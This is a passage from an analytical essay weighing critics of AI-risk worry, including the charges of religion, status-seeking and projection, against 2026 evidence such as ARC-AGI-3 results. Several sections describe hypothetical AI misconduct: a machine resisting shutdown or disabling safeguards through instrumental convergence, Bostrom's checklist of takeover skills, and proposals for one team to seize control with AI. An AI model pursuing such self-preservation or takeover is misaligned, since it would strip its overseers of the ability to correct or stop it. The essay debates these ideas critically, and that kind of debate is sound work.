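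The same reply lists ten researchers, among them Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Geoffrey Hinton, to show that respected people shared the concern. It includes nothing about their views on living forever, so the list is only indirect evidence that researchers could worry about AI without embracing transhumanism, the hope that technology will carry people beyond their biological limits. Still, most of the ten had made their names in mainstream computer science, where holding that hope doesn't help anyone get a job.

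### Dogmas and distant dates

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, of the Oxford Internet Institute, made the most serious version of the charge. Floridi (2015), in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, attributed three dogmas to what he called the Church of Singularitarians:

1. Superintelligence is likely to arrive in the foreseeable future.
2. Humanity runs a major risk of being dominated by it.
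3. The present generation has a primary duty to prevent it or make it benign.

Floridi called this creed irrefutable, like any view based on faith. He also remarked that its believers prefer dates close enough to worry about but so distant that nobody will be around when they prove wrong. By contrast, he admired Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, who predicted in 1995 that the internet would collapse the next year and promised to eat his words if it didn't. In 1997 Metcalfe put the article in a food processor and drank it. Floridi, to his credit, also offered a bet, on the Turing test.

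The three dogmas differ in how testable they are. A forecast that superintelligence will arrive by a certain date can be tested, though slowly, and progress should make it look more or less likely long before that date. The risk of domination is harder to test because a direct trial might itself be the catastrophe. A duty is a moral claim, so no experiment could refute it, but the same is true of the duty to relieve poverty.

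Floridi complained that Singularitarians sometimes retreat to the conditional claim that if superintelligence appeared, we would be in deep trouble. He agreed, but added that we would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. He gave the physicist Stephen Hawking the same answer in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*. This is a large concession, because Floridi accepted that a superintelligent machine would be dangerous and disputed only that anyone was likely to build one. His case therefore depends on how remote the technology really was.

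Floridi also argued against extrapolating from past growth. He quoted a joke from The Economist about turkeys, whose average weight had risen from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30 pounds. On that trend, they would be as big as people in 150 years and would dwarf the planet within 6,000. Growth that looks exponential often levels off, and Floridi suspected that computing would do the same. It may, but we can't tell from the shape of the curve whether it will level off below human ability or far above it.

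A critic of Floridi objected in The Next Web (2016) that something that hasn't happened yet may still happen. The same is true of the arrival of the Four Horsemen, so the objection doesn't answer Floridi. Later that year, in the essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), Floridi compared the future of AI to a dark room where people panic about monsters when they could turn on the light. This comparison is flawed because nobody in 2016 could inspect the machines of 2026.

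Floridi also mocked an opposing Church of AItheists, whose members hold that computers can never think and keep raising the standard as computers improve. Yet his own position is hard to test. In *Ultraintelligent Machines*, which he wrote a few years later, he rates the intelligence of current and foreseeable technology as that of an abacus, "i.e., zero", and argues that adding zeros never produces anything else. He had already accepted in 2015 that machines outperform people at more and more tasks, so it is unclear what any machine could do to change his mind.

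Cegłowski put the complaint about evidence more simply, calling AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test by experiment with the technology of the day. MIRI's author granted much of this and called the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI "a huge problem". The author proposed stating ideas so precisely that a critic could find the error on a whiteboard, and encouraging other researchers who worked on problems closer to existing systems. Checking ideas on a whiteboard can expose a contradiction, but it can't show that they describe the machines people will actually build.

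### The visitors in robes

Cegłowski proposed an "outside view" for deciding without settling any of these arguments. He imagined robed visitors who make an irrefutable case for their UFO but live in a remote compound and speak in unison. He thought you should trust your experience of cults over their argument.

Maciej Cegłowski distrusted persuasive arguments because bad ones had convinced him before. He used to drive home at night listening to a radio show about conspiracies, and sometimes he pulled over, sure that a UFO was about to abduct him. He also drew on Scott Alexander, who as a young man had found one crackpot history after another convincing, although they contradicted each other, and had concluded that he couldn't trust his own judgement in such matters. If a clever talker can make a false claim as convincing to you as a true one, then feeling convinced is almost no evidence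 that the claim is true.

MIRI's author replied that appearances matter much less once you have heard the arguments. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. This is sound advice for readers who can tell good arguments from bad, but Cegłowski doubted that people can.

A better example in the reply is a hypothetical prediction by the agronomist Norman Borlaug that he would save a billion lives. Someone taking the outside view would have rejected it, because hardly anyone in history could truthfully say the same. Such a rule would reject every correct prediction of something unprecedented. This does little harm where people can cheaply run the experiment anyway, but it could be disastrous where they can't.

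The example of the robes also assumes a particular reference class, the group of similar cases that a judgement relies on. A remote compound and speech in unison suggest that a group controls its members' beliefs, and that they would repeat the claim whether or not it was true. Cegłowski needed similar signs of control for the example to count against AI risk, but much of his evidence was about the claim itself, namely its enormous stakes, its urgency and the strange beliefs that accompany it. *Taboo "Outside View"* lists the reaction that an idea sounds like "doomsday cult material" as one of several different things people call the outside view.

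In its stricter sense, the outside view means counting how similar cases turned out. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried this for superhuman AI. He calls the exercise rough and non-academic, and its results depend heavily on which cases are chosen for comparison. He uses the weighted averages below as starting points for estimating risk over fifty years.

| Comparison | What he measured | Average |
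|---|---|---|
| Species that met a newly arrived, far more capable species | Share that died out | 6.69% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Estimated chance of human extinction | 3.94% |
| Known threats such as asteroids and supernovae | Estimated chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest. The figure for inventions depends heavily on his statistical assumptions, since no invention has yet wiped out humanity. His starting probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the comparisons. His main comparisons did not include Cegłowski's comparison with failed prophecies of doom, which would presumably have given a lower number. But that comparison is also flawed, because nobody would be left to record a prophecy of extinction that came true.

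Past alarms about health and the environment are a fairer test of whether such scepticism would have dismissed true warnings. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), written for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that other writers had described as needless regulation. About a third turned out to be real risks. One was acid rain, which sceptics had called little or no threat to American forests until a federal programme found damage to high-altitude spruce and fir. In another third, the science was still unsettled. Only four were clear mistakes, including the American response to swine flu in 1976.

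People who call alarms false are therefore often wrong, but this doesn't mean that most alarms are true. Hansen and Tickner counted an alarm as false only if a government had regulated the supposed danger, so they left out the claimed link between the measles vaccine and autism. Acid rain was also something scientists could measure in a forest, whereas no superintelligence existed to measure in 2016.

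Some evidence supports judging warnings from the outside. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book in which Allan Mazur of Syracuse University looked back at 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971. Mazur considered who first raised each alarm, the biases of its main sponsors and the kind of press coverage it received. He found that some signs visible from the start help separate true warnings from false ones, though not with certainty. Cegłowski was therefore right that a careful person should look at the messengers, but clues about sources and sponsors would have served him better than the tone of the message.

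### What a faith would predict

The AI risk community published the comparison with religion before most of its critics made it. James Hughes's *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (2008) appeared as a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited. Millennialism is the expectation that the present world will end and a perfect one will replace it. Hughes found the same impulse in revolutionary socialism and fascism, so a movement can have it without believing in a god. Cegłowski made a similar link when he recalled how communists had excused shortages by promising to fix the world first. Hughes warned that millennialism can make people exaggerate a catastrophe, underestimate it or give up on preventing it. He wanted people to know about the bias so that they could assess the risk without it.

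Recent research suggests that people who expect the end of the world don't all behave alike. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of how such views shape responses to threats like climate change and AI. UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that people who thought divine forces control the apocalypse were less likely to support preventive measures. The findings concern the general public, not AI researchers, but they count against treating all beliefs in doom as the same, and by Floridi's own account the Singularitarians considered prevention their main duty.

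Other scholars now find religion in so much of the technology world that the label has lost some of its force as a criticism. The Immanent Frame's *the future of the religious past* (2026) discusses Silicon Valley as a source of new religions, starting from decades of research that has redrawn the line between religious and secular. If religion is this broad, showing that AI risk has a religious side gives little evidence about whether the fear is sound. Narrower versions of the charge, however, lead to different expectations about what the believers would do.

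| Version of the charge | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The ideas have a religious form (Lawrence, and Singler as description) | Religious language persists, and groups with rituals or open worship appear | The subject comes to look like ordinary research |
| The belief meets a need for immortality (Cegłowski) | Concern stays concentrated among people who hope to live forever, and they resist delay | People without that hope share the concern, and worried people ask for delay |
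| No evidence can refute the belief (Floridi) | Believers avoid near dates, postpone them when they pass and ignore experiments | Believers name dates, run experiments and change their minds |

The expectation about delay is especially useful because hope and fear lead to opposite preferences. Someone who counts on a friendly AI to cure death loses with every year of delay and may die before it arrives, while someone who mainly fears an unfriendly AI benefits from delay. MIRI's author also made a forecast that can be checked against the claim about religious form, telling newcomers worried about developing a hero complex in the January 2017 reply that, with luck, in ten years the work would "just feel like normal research".

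## The charge of status-seeking, power and projection

Cegłowski's comparison with religion was part of a longer complaint about what the fear of AI did to the people who held it. In the second half of the Idle Words talk, he said that believers won respect by being outlandish, had found an excuse to seek power, and feared a monster that was a distorted image of themselves. Two better-known writers, the science fiction author Ted Chiang and the psychologist Steven Pinker, made their own versions of the last charge.

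### A reward for outlandish ideas

Cegłowski thought that AI risk enthusiasts gave more credit to people with stranger ideas, because they saw a strange conclusion as a sign of the courage to follow an argument to the end. If he was right, the group's views would drift toward the extreme even if every member was honest, since cautious members would have less influence. This would happen whether or not AI was dangerous, so outsiders could learn very little about the danger from the group's alarm.

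His example was Kurzweil, who believed he would never die and had worked at Google for several years. MIRI's author, also going by impressions, replied that crazier ideas may make more headlines but didn't seem to attract more talent or money. The author added that researchers engaged more with Bostrom than with Kurzweil because Bostrom had thought his ideas through.

Members of the community also treated strangeness as a disadvantage. LessWrong's *Weirdness Points* describes the ability to persuade people of weird-sounding things as a limited resource, an idea already set out in *You have a set amount of “weirdness points”. Spend them wisely* (2014), two years before Cegłowski's talk. But this advice was about dealing with outsiders, so members could still have admired strange views among themselves.

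Grants are better evidence, because a funder has to choose what to fund. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI, one of the most pessimistic groups in the field, about $1.5 million a year for two years. Its advisers and eight outside academics reviewed a selection of MIRI's recent work and found most of it "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers compared the total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. The same year it gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch an academic centre under Stuart Russell, according to its *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016).

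Open Philanthropy counted MIRI's unusually high estimate of the chance of catastrophe in MIRI's favour, because it wanted a variety of views in the field. But it also complained that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) shows that it raised its support a year later to $3.75 million over three years. That is $1.25 million a year, slightly more than the $1.1 million a year for Russell's centre. Open Philanthropy would not have hesitated in 2016 if it simply rewarded extremity, though it would hardly have come back with more money if it penalised it.

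Open Philanthropy later offered prizes for challenges to its views, in a 2023 contest that drew 135 entries on when powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winning entries, with prizes totaling $225,000. Most of them argued for lower risk or a later arrival, and one was Freitas-Groff's attempt to estimate the risk from similar cases. Their success is less impressive given that the contest had asked for disagreement. Schukraft also wrote that the entries had not changed the judges' views very much, so it is less clear that dissenters gained influence as well as money.

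In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues studied the community's forums, forecasts, research papers and prize contests, and argued that its ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes their findings as a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, with a risk that everyone ends up thinking alike. This supports Matthews's complaint about insularity more than Cegłowski's about extremity, because where reputation matters most, people gain by agreeing with whoever is respected, who may be a moderate.

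### A reason to take control first

Cegłowski's complaint about power is more serious. He said that people who expect a superintelligence to take over the world use that expectation to justify taking over first, so that they can fix the world before AI breaks it. People can reason this way in good faith. If someone is going to build a machine that can overpower everyone else, and whoever builds it will decide what it does, then anyone who thinks they are more careful than their rivals should want to build it first. Most people do think this, so an honest person and a power-hungry one can end up making the same argument.

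He also thought believers had begun to imitate the machine they imagined, a habit he called "AI cosplay". Bostrom had listed six skills an AI would need to take over the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Cegłowski said believers in Silicon Valley seemed to be following this "quasi-sociopathic checklist". His favourite example was Sam Altman, whom he described as the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, without mentioning OpenAI. Altman had teams working on reinventing cities and, Cegłowski said, was secretly doing political work to swing the 2016 election. He predicted that such behaviour by the technology elite would provoke a backlash from non-technical people who don't like being manipulated.

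The checklist is weak evidence that belief in AI caused the behaviour it lists. Any ambitious company makes plans, develops technology and tries to be productive, and advertisers manipulate people as part of their job. To show that fear of AI causes this behaviour, Cegłowski would have to compare believers with equally rich and powerful people who aren't worried about AI. MIRI's author agreed that treating people as pawns is dangerous but doubted that people who work on AI alignment do it more than other programmers.

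The author added that nobody would set the nuclear security budget by how much they liked the temperament of Leo Szilard, a physicist who helped start the American atomic bomb project. That is right about the budget, but temperament matters a great deal to the question of whom to trust with the technology, which Cegłowski was also asking.

MIRI's author also wanted developers to give the first very capable systems modest goals, because overconfident developers could do great harm. But Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that he knew "a bunch" of people close to effective altruism and the rationalist community who argued for taking control, sometimes jokingly and sometimes seriously. They said the best or only way to reduce existential risk was for one careful team to build a safe AI and use it to forcibly shut down every rival project. Critch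 considered the argument flawed and harmful to institutions that adopt it, and he thought the successful AI laboratories did not hold it. He may have overestimated how common the view was, since he was writing against it, but his account shows that Cegłowski hadn't invented it.

Cegłowski joked that the industry was full of rich men who thought they were Batman, and that nobody wanted to be Robin. One way to test for this motive is to see how people respond to giving up control. Unlike someone who uses the danger as an excuse and will keep finding reasons to stay in charge, a person who only wants to contain it should accept outside control over their own project as well as their rivals', and should be content to help another careful team win.

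Cegłowski's prediction of a backlash is harder to test. He gave no date, and people might turn against AI companies because they fear for their jobs, which would not confirm his claim that people would resent being manipulated.

### A devil in their own image

Cegłowski compared believers to nine-year-olds camping in the backyard who play with flashlights in their tent and mistake their own shadows for a monster. The fiction writer Chiang (2017) developed a similar idea in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. He started from an example Musk had given in an interview, in which an AI assigned to pick strawberries keeps improving itself until it covers the whole Earth in strawberry fields and humanity dies out as a side effect. Most people find this absurd, but Chiang suggested that technologists find it plausible because they are used to companies that behave the same way, growing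 exponentially and destroying competitors until they have a monopoly.

Chiang argued that both the strawberry machine and corporations lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what you are doing is a good idea. The people in charge of corporations may be capable of insight, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. One of his examples was Uber, which persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings. He found it ironic that anyone hoped to align superintelligent AI with human goals when society had done nothing to align Facebook or Amazon with the public good.

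Chiang concluded that the fears about AI were "probably genuine". He considered a more cynical explanation, that technology companies were using AI to distract the public from their own conduct, but rejected it because Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was fairly complacent about AI. If the fears were a distraction, Chiang reasoned, Zuckerberg would have been issuing the loudest warnings. He thought Musk and Bill Gates expected a superintelligence to stop at nothing because that had been their own attitude in business.

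But Zuckerberg is also a problem for Chiang's own explanation. Facebook, with its old motto "Move fast and break things", is one of his main examples of a ruthless company. If running such a company led people to imagine ruthless machines, Zuckerberg should have been among the people most afraid of them.

The fear is also older than the companies. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker recalls that the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the early 1950s about machines that learn and make decisions but would "in no way be obliged" to make the ones we would want. MIRI's author quoted a 1959 novel by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, whom Cegłowski had recommended as a cure for Silicon Valley's imagination. One of Lem's characters describes military computers on both sides of an ocean that keep demanding their own expansion, until parliaments can no longer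 refuse. Lem wrote under communism, so he can hardly have been projecting start-up habits. If he had the superpowers' arms race in mind, as a defender of Chiang could argue, then the idea comes from competition in general, which includes companies racing to build AI.

### Pinker's alpha males

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defined intelligence as the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and argued that it doesn't supply the goal. In his view, some humans want to dominate others because natural selection shaped their brains that way, but an engineered machine would have no such history. He found it telling that many technologists never imagined AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems without wanting to conquer anyone. In *We're told to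 fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), he compared the fear of AI to worrying that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle.

Bostrom and MIRI agreed with Pinker that a very capable mind could have almost any goal, a claim known in the field as the orthogonality thesis. But in their argument the danger doesn't depend on a lust for power. Whatever a machine is trying to do, it will usually achieve more if it keeps running, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for some of the same steps. Pinker had asked why an AI would want to disable its safeguards, and the answer is that they might interfere with its goal. In a later debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he still described the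 fear as one of an "alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters under *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that he had not dealt with instrumental convergence.

Pinker did respond to the related worry that an AI might follow an instruction too literally, and he called such scenarios self-refuting. He argued that they assume people are clever enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. They also assume the machine is brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what people meant. The point about testing is fair, as long as developers are careful. The point about stupidity is weaker because, as Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and goals implies, a machine could understand what people want without wanting it too.

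Chiang and Pinker also disagree about what intelligence is. Chiang expects a machine with human-level understanding to question its goals, as most adults can. Pinker holds that intelligence supplies no goals, and if he is right, a superintelligent strawberry picker might never see a reason to stop. If Chiang is right about companies, the market may not reward engineers for building in safeguards, and Pinker was too confident that they would do so out of "common sense".

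### Stars and fusion plants

Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in January 2018, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that companies resemble runaway machines, because both are optimisers, processes that push relentlessly toward one goal, as evolution does toward reproduction and capitalism toward money. Facebook's employees know that people value offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on this. A superintelligence might likewise understand human values and not care about them.

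Alexander could not see how this likeness made dangerous AI less plausible. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but it would be absurd to argue that stars are the real fusion plants and that nobody will ever build one.

The comparison may even support the fear. Companies show that something clever can pursue a narrow goal at the expense of what people value, even when every part of it is a human being with ordinary feelings. The evidence is modest, because companies have not destroyed civilisation. Courts, competitors and employees restrain them, and nobody knew in 2018 whether a superintelligent machine would be easier or harder to restrain. Alexander himself warned against taking the comparison too far.

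As a psychiatrist, Alexander also distrusted the diagnosis of projection. He described amateur therapists who hear a patient say that her husband hates their children, decide that she unconsciously hates them herself, and are shocked when the husband turns out to be abusing the children. Such explanations are easy to invent, and he made up several for ideas that are true. In one, physicists believe in black holes because superstars like Einstein suck up resources that universities should spend on the humanities. If these explanations work equally well for true and false beliefs, we can't use them to tell which beliefs are false.

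Alexander added that the worry began outside Silicon Valley, with Bostrom in Oxford and Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time. He wrote that the philosopher David Chalmers and Stephen Hawking had endorsed it before the technology tycoons did. He also pointed out that many Hollywood celebrities warn about global warming, and that the awful behaviour recently revealed in Hollywood is no reason to think the planet isn't warming.

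Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was writing about capitalism and used AI only to examine it. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) had interpreted the essay the same way. One commenter under Alexander's post mentioned the science fiction writer Charles Stross, who called corporations "slow AI" and used their history to predict how AI might develop, without dismissing the danger. Another argued that Chiang's concern was part of the AI problem, because the most likely builders of a very powerful AI were companies that cared mainly about money.

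This reading fits most of Chiang's essay, but he also argued that the danger was unreal. Superintelligence is so poorly defined, he wrote, that people could just as easily imagine a kindly genie, or a mathematician who spends all its time proving theorems. A commenter answered that if superintelligence could equally well take any of a billion forms, there is little reason to think most would be safe to live with. Another noted that a harmless theorem-prover in one laboratory wouldn't stop a dangerous AI from appearing somewhere else.

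### Warnings that cost money

Chiang grants that the fear is sincere, but offers a reason why technologists would find one kind of disaster easy to imagine whether or not it was likely. If he is right, Musk's worry is weaker evidence that such a disaster is likely, but Bostrom's arguments are unaffected.

Chiang's explanation predicts that technologists who can't see moderation as a virtue won't show much of it when they build AI themselves, even if they believe AI is dangerous. They would warn the public and keep racing, and they would drop a safety measure when it reduced their revenue or threatened their lead. It would count against Chiang if a company chose a delay that hurt its business, or gave real support to rules that limit its own work.

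In the January 2017 reply, MIRI's author also worried that companies might not choose safer systems with limited goals if this meant giving up some annual profit or falling behind competitors. If profit did override the companies' own warnings, Chiang was right about the companies, but their behaviour would also make the fear he was explaining away more reasonable.

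## Whether the technology was as remote as the critics said

People are most tempted to explain a fear by looking at those who feel it when there seems to be nothing to fear, but they will regret this if the danger turns out to be real. Cegłowski, Chiang, Floridi and Lawrence were fairly sure that the fear of AI had no real basis, because they thought advanced AI was a long way off. They therefore looked for another source of the worry. They had different reasons for thinking the technology was remote, and some of those reasons have lasted much better than others.

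### Floridi's aubergine

Floridi went furthest, writing in 2015 that true AI was logically possible but "utterly implausible", because "we have no idea how we may begin to engineer it". He attributed this partly to how little we understand about our own brains, and concluded that any concern about superintelligence was laughable.

In July 2013 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said that many people in AI expected a computer to pass the Turing test within about five years. In this test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Floridi distrusted forecasts from people with "abundant financial reasons" to make them, and he bet against this one. He promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest, before 16 July 2018.

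No program won the gold medal, then or later. The contest dropped its traditional format after 2018 and had closed by 2020. Floridi's bet was even safer than it sounded, because he equated the gold medal with passing the Turing test, while the rules reserved the medal for a program that could also handle pictures and sound.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, later ran proper experiments on the question. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each participant had a five-minute conversation with a single partner, either a person or a program. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans 67% of the time.

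Their 2025 experiment used Turing's three-party format. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes how each interrogator chatted with a person and a program side by side for five minutes, or fifteen in a repeat of the study, and then picked the human. Nearly 500 people took part, some students at the university and the rest from an online panel. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so they found the program more convincing than the person. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, about as often as the people it was up against.

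Floridi, a former Loebner judge, complained that interrogators often fail the test themselves by asking useless questions such as "Do you like ice cream?" That probably explains some of the result. The interrogators picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, as the human 23% of the time, which nobody asking good questions would do. But they correctly identified ELIZA as the machine in about three conversations out of four, so they could tell a bad imitation from a good one.

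The more serious limitation is that the models did this well only when the researchers told them to play a particular kind of person. Without those instructions GPT-4.5 fell to 36%. Bergen thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", since the models won partly by making the mistakes a human would. So the bet was right as of its date, and a program has since passed the test it was based on, but neither fact is much evidence about whether true AI was implausible. To judge that, we need a test of solving unfamiliar problems.

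### Games without rules

Floridi thought machines did well because "memory", by which he meant algorithms and immense datasets, outperforms intelligence at many tasks. In his view, a machine could beat us at chess or find the fastest route home and still be no cleverer than a toaster. Lawrence had a similar view of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016. In *Future of AI 5* he called it extremely impressive but "domain-focussed and data-inefficient", and a long way from human intelligence. If Floridi and Lawrence were right, a machine should do badly on a problem it has never seen when it has few examples to learn from.

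The ARC-AGI puzzles, designed by the researcher François Chollet, test this directly. The latest set, introduced by the ARC Prize Foundation in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar conventions, such as green for go, so the player has to try things and work out what counts as winning. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. In March 2026, humans could solve every game and the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

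| Date in 2026 | System | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Leading AI models | Below 1% |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, setup adapted to OpenAI's models | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra, adapted setup | 100% |
| December | Tufa Labs, winner of the public competition | 72.56% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which adds that Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the perfect score in November, along with users' complaints about the model's failures elsewhere. The competition result is from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Anyone can run the winning entries for free without an internet connection.

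The gap between Astra's two September scores started an argument. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin 2026) disputes the higher score. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it decides to write down. The adapted harness, which produced the higher score, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. Neither feature gives the model any information about the games. A person who forgot their train of thought after every move and had only a notepad would also play worse. The harness accounts for the 37 points between the two scores, but even the lower score is far beyond anything a model could do in March.

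A better objection is that the models had seen similar puzzles before. The designers suspect that leading models trained on enormous numbers of puzzles like those in the first two ARC-AGI series, "either incidentally or intentionally". They noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although nobody had told it the code. Results on the older puzzles may therefore owe something to memory, as Floridi would have expected. For the third series, the designers made it harder to rely on memory by checking that each game differed from the others and from existing video games, so Astra still had to work out the rules of each game, however much it had trained on similar ones.

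The memory theory explains mathematical results less well. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentioned that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that any network that stays connected when a single link fails has a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice. Mathematicians had worked on it since the 1970s, so there was no proof for the model to remember. The same model had also finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, a very different task, whereas AlphaGo could only play Go.

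Oddly, GPT-5.6 Sol was bad at the ARC-AGI-3 games, at least until OpenAI let it keep its reasoning between moves. A human who could settle a famous conjecture would not get stuck on the second level of a puzzle game. *ARC-AGI-3* explains such unevenness by arguing that models do well where they have plenty of background knowledge and answers can be checked exactly. Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic about this kind of AI, agrees. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls Astra a genuine advance but expects "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks".

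Lawrence described AlphaGo correctly. His complaint about narrowness no longer fits the best models. His complaint about data holds only in part, because a model can now learn a new game in fewer moves than most people but has usually been trained beforehand on far more text than any person could read.

Floridi took his examples of true AI from films, including HAL 9000 and Samantha, the voice in *Her*. If he meant a machine with an inner life, test scores can't settle whether he was right. If he meant a machine that can work out unfamiliar problems about as well as people can, he was wrong to call it utterly implausible. His reason has failed too, because engineers built such machines without first understanding the brain. They don't understand the machines very well either. Marcus finds it disappointing how little outsiders know about how Astra works.

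### Pouring in the data

Cegłowski better anticipated how the technology would develop. In his Idle Words talk of October 2016, he said that AI was succeeding by "pouring absolutely massive amounts of data into relatively simple neural networks", not through complex algorithms that improve themselves. He thought the breakthroughs depended much more on having the data than on clever new methods.

Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, the following year. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models then kept improving without further design changes, purely because companies trained them on more data with more computing power. This was the dominant approach from 2019 to 2024. Cegłowski's 2016 forecast left out computing power, but it was impressive for a programmer giving a comic talk. Lawrence and Floridi had also noticed the importance of data.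 All three were arguing against a scenario in which a program rewrites its own code, which is a poor description of how GPT-4 was developed.

Cegłowski was wrong to find the dependence on data reassuring. He took it as evidence that real AI had little to do with superintelligence, and so did not consider how far the method could go.

He was partly right about its limits as well. Language models that had only absorbed data did badly on the first ARC-AGI puzzles and still did in March 2026. Letting models reason step by step before answering, as OpenAI's o1 and o3 did from late 2024, raised the scores. A sceptic who bet in 2016 that data alone would never be enough would have a decent case today, though developers were free to use other methods as well.

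### Nothing to tweak

Cegłowski's main technical argument was about self-improvement. He said trained networks are opaque and "there's no place to recursively tweak" them to make them better, short of retraining on even more data. Likewise, he said, he couldn't find the part of his own brain that was good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat the procedure until he became the greatest neurosurgeon who ever lived.

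Models are still opaque, but developers have found many ways to adjust them. One is to change how long a model thinks. In the standard harness, ARC Prize recorded 38.6% for Astra at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, with the same underlying model. The maximum-effort run also cost less, $26,098 compared with $48,090, because a model that plans better needs fewer moves.

Retraining on more data also turned out to be less of an obstacle than Cegłowski assumed, because models can make the data. The designers of *ARC-AGI-3* describe the procedure:

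1. Ask a model to invent new tasks of a certain kind.
2. Have it solve them.
3. Check the solutions automatically and keep the reasoning that worked.
4. Train the model on that reasoning, and start again.

They say this can produce millions of tasks. In this loop, a model helps to improve itself, which Cegłowski said these networks didn't allow. The third step has a serious limitation, because a computer can check a puzzle, a piece of code or a formal proof, but no program can check whether a foreign policy is wise or a novel is good.

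Another part of his argument has held up better. Cegłowski said that a sudden takeoff requires some single feature of the AI that can be optimised repeatedly to make it better at improving itself. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry in which AI agents write and test programs to solve the puzzles. Records of the agents' work went into training a helper model that made the system run faster, a modest example of AI improving AI. But the high scores came from many separate choices about design and training rather than from any single component. That is much closer to Cegłowski's densely connected brain than to a program whose intelligence depends on one feature.

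Chiang made a broader version of the argument in a 2021 New Yorker essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, quotes his conclusion that the more we examine the underlying assumptions, "the less plausible the idea of an intelligence explosion becomes". Taken literally, the essay's title has aged badly. Models produce training data for other models, and people write software, including AI software, with successful coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

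An intelligence explosion needs more than that, because people would have to contribute less and less to each new generation. The ARC-AGI-3 paper, from spring 2026, still described the latest models as "bottlenecked by human intelligence" and put machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" well out of reach. That judgement already looks dated, given what models did in mathematics and on the ARC-AGI-3 test itself within the next six months. Still, puzzle scores don't show how much of the improvement came from AI and how much from the engineers. Chiang's doubt about the explosion has a mixed record, since the first steps he thought unlikely have happened but the runaway process has not been shown.

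### Decades of nappies

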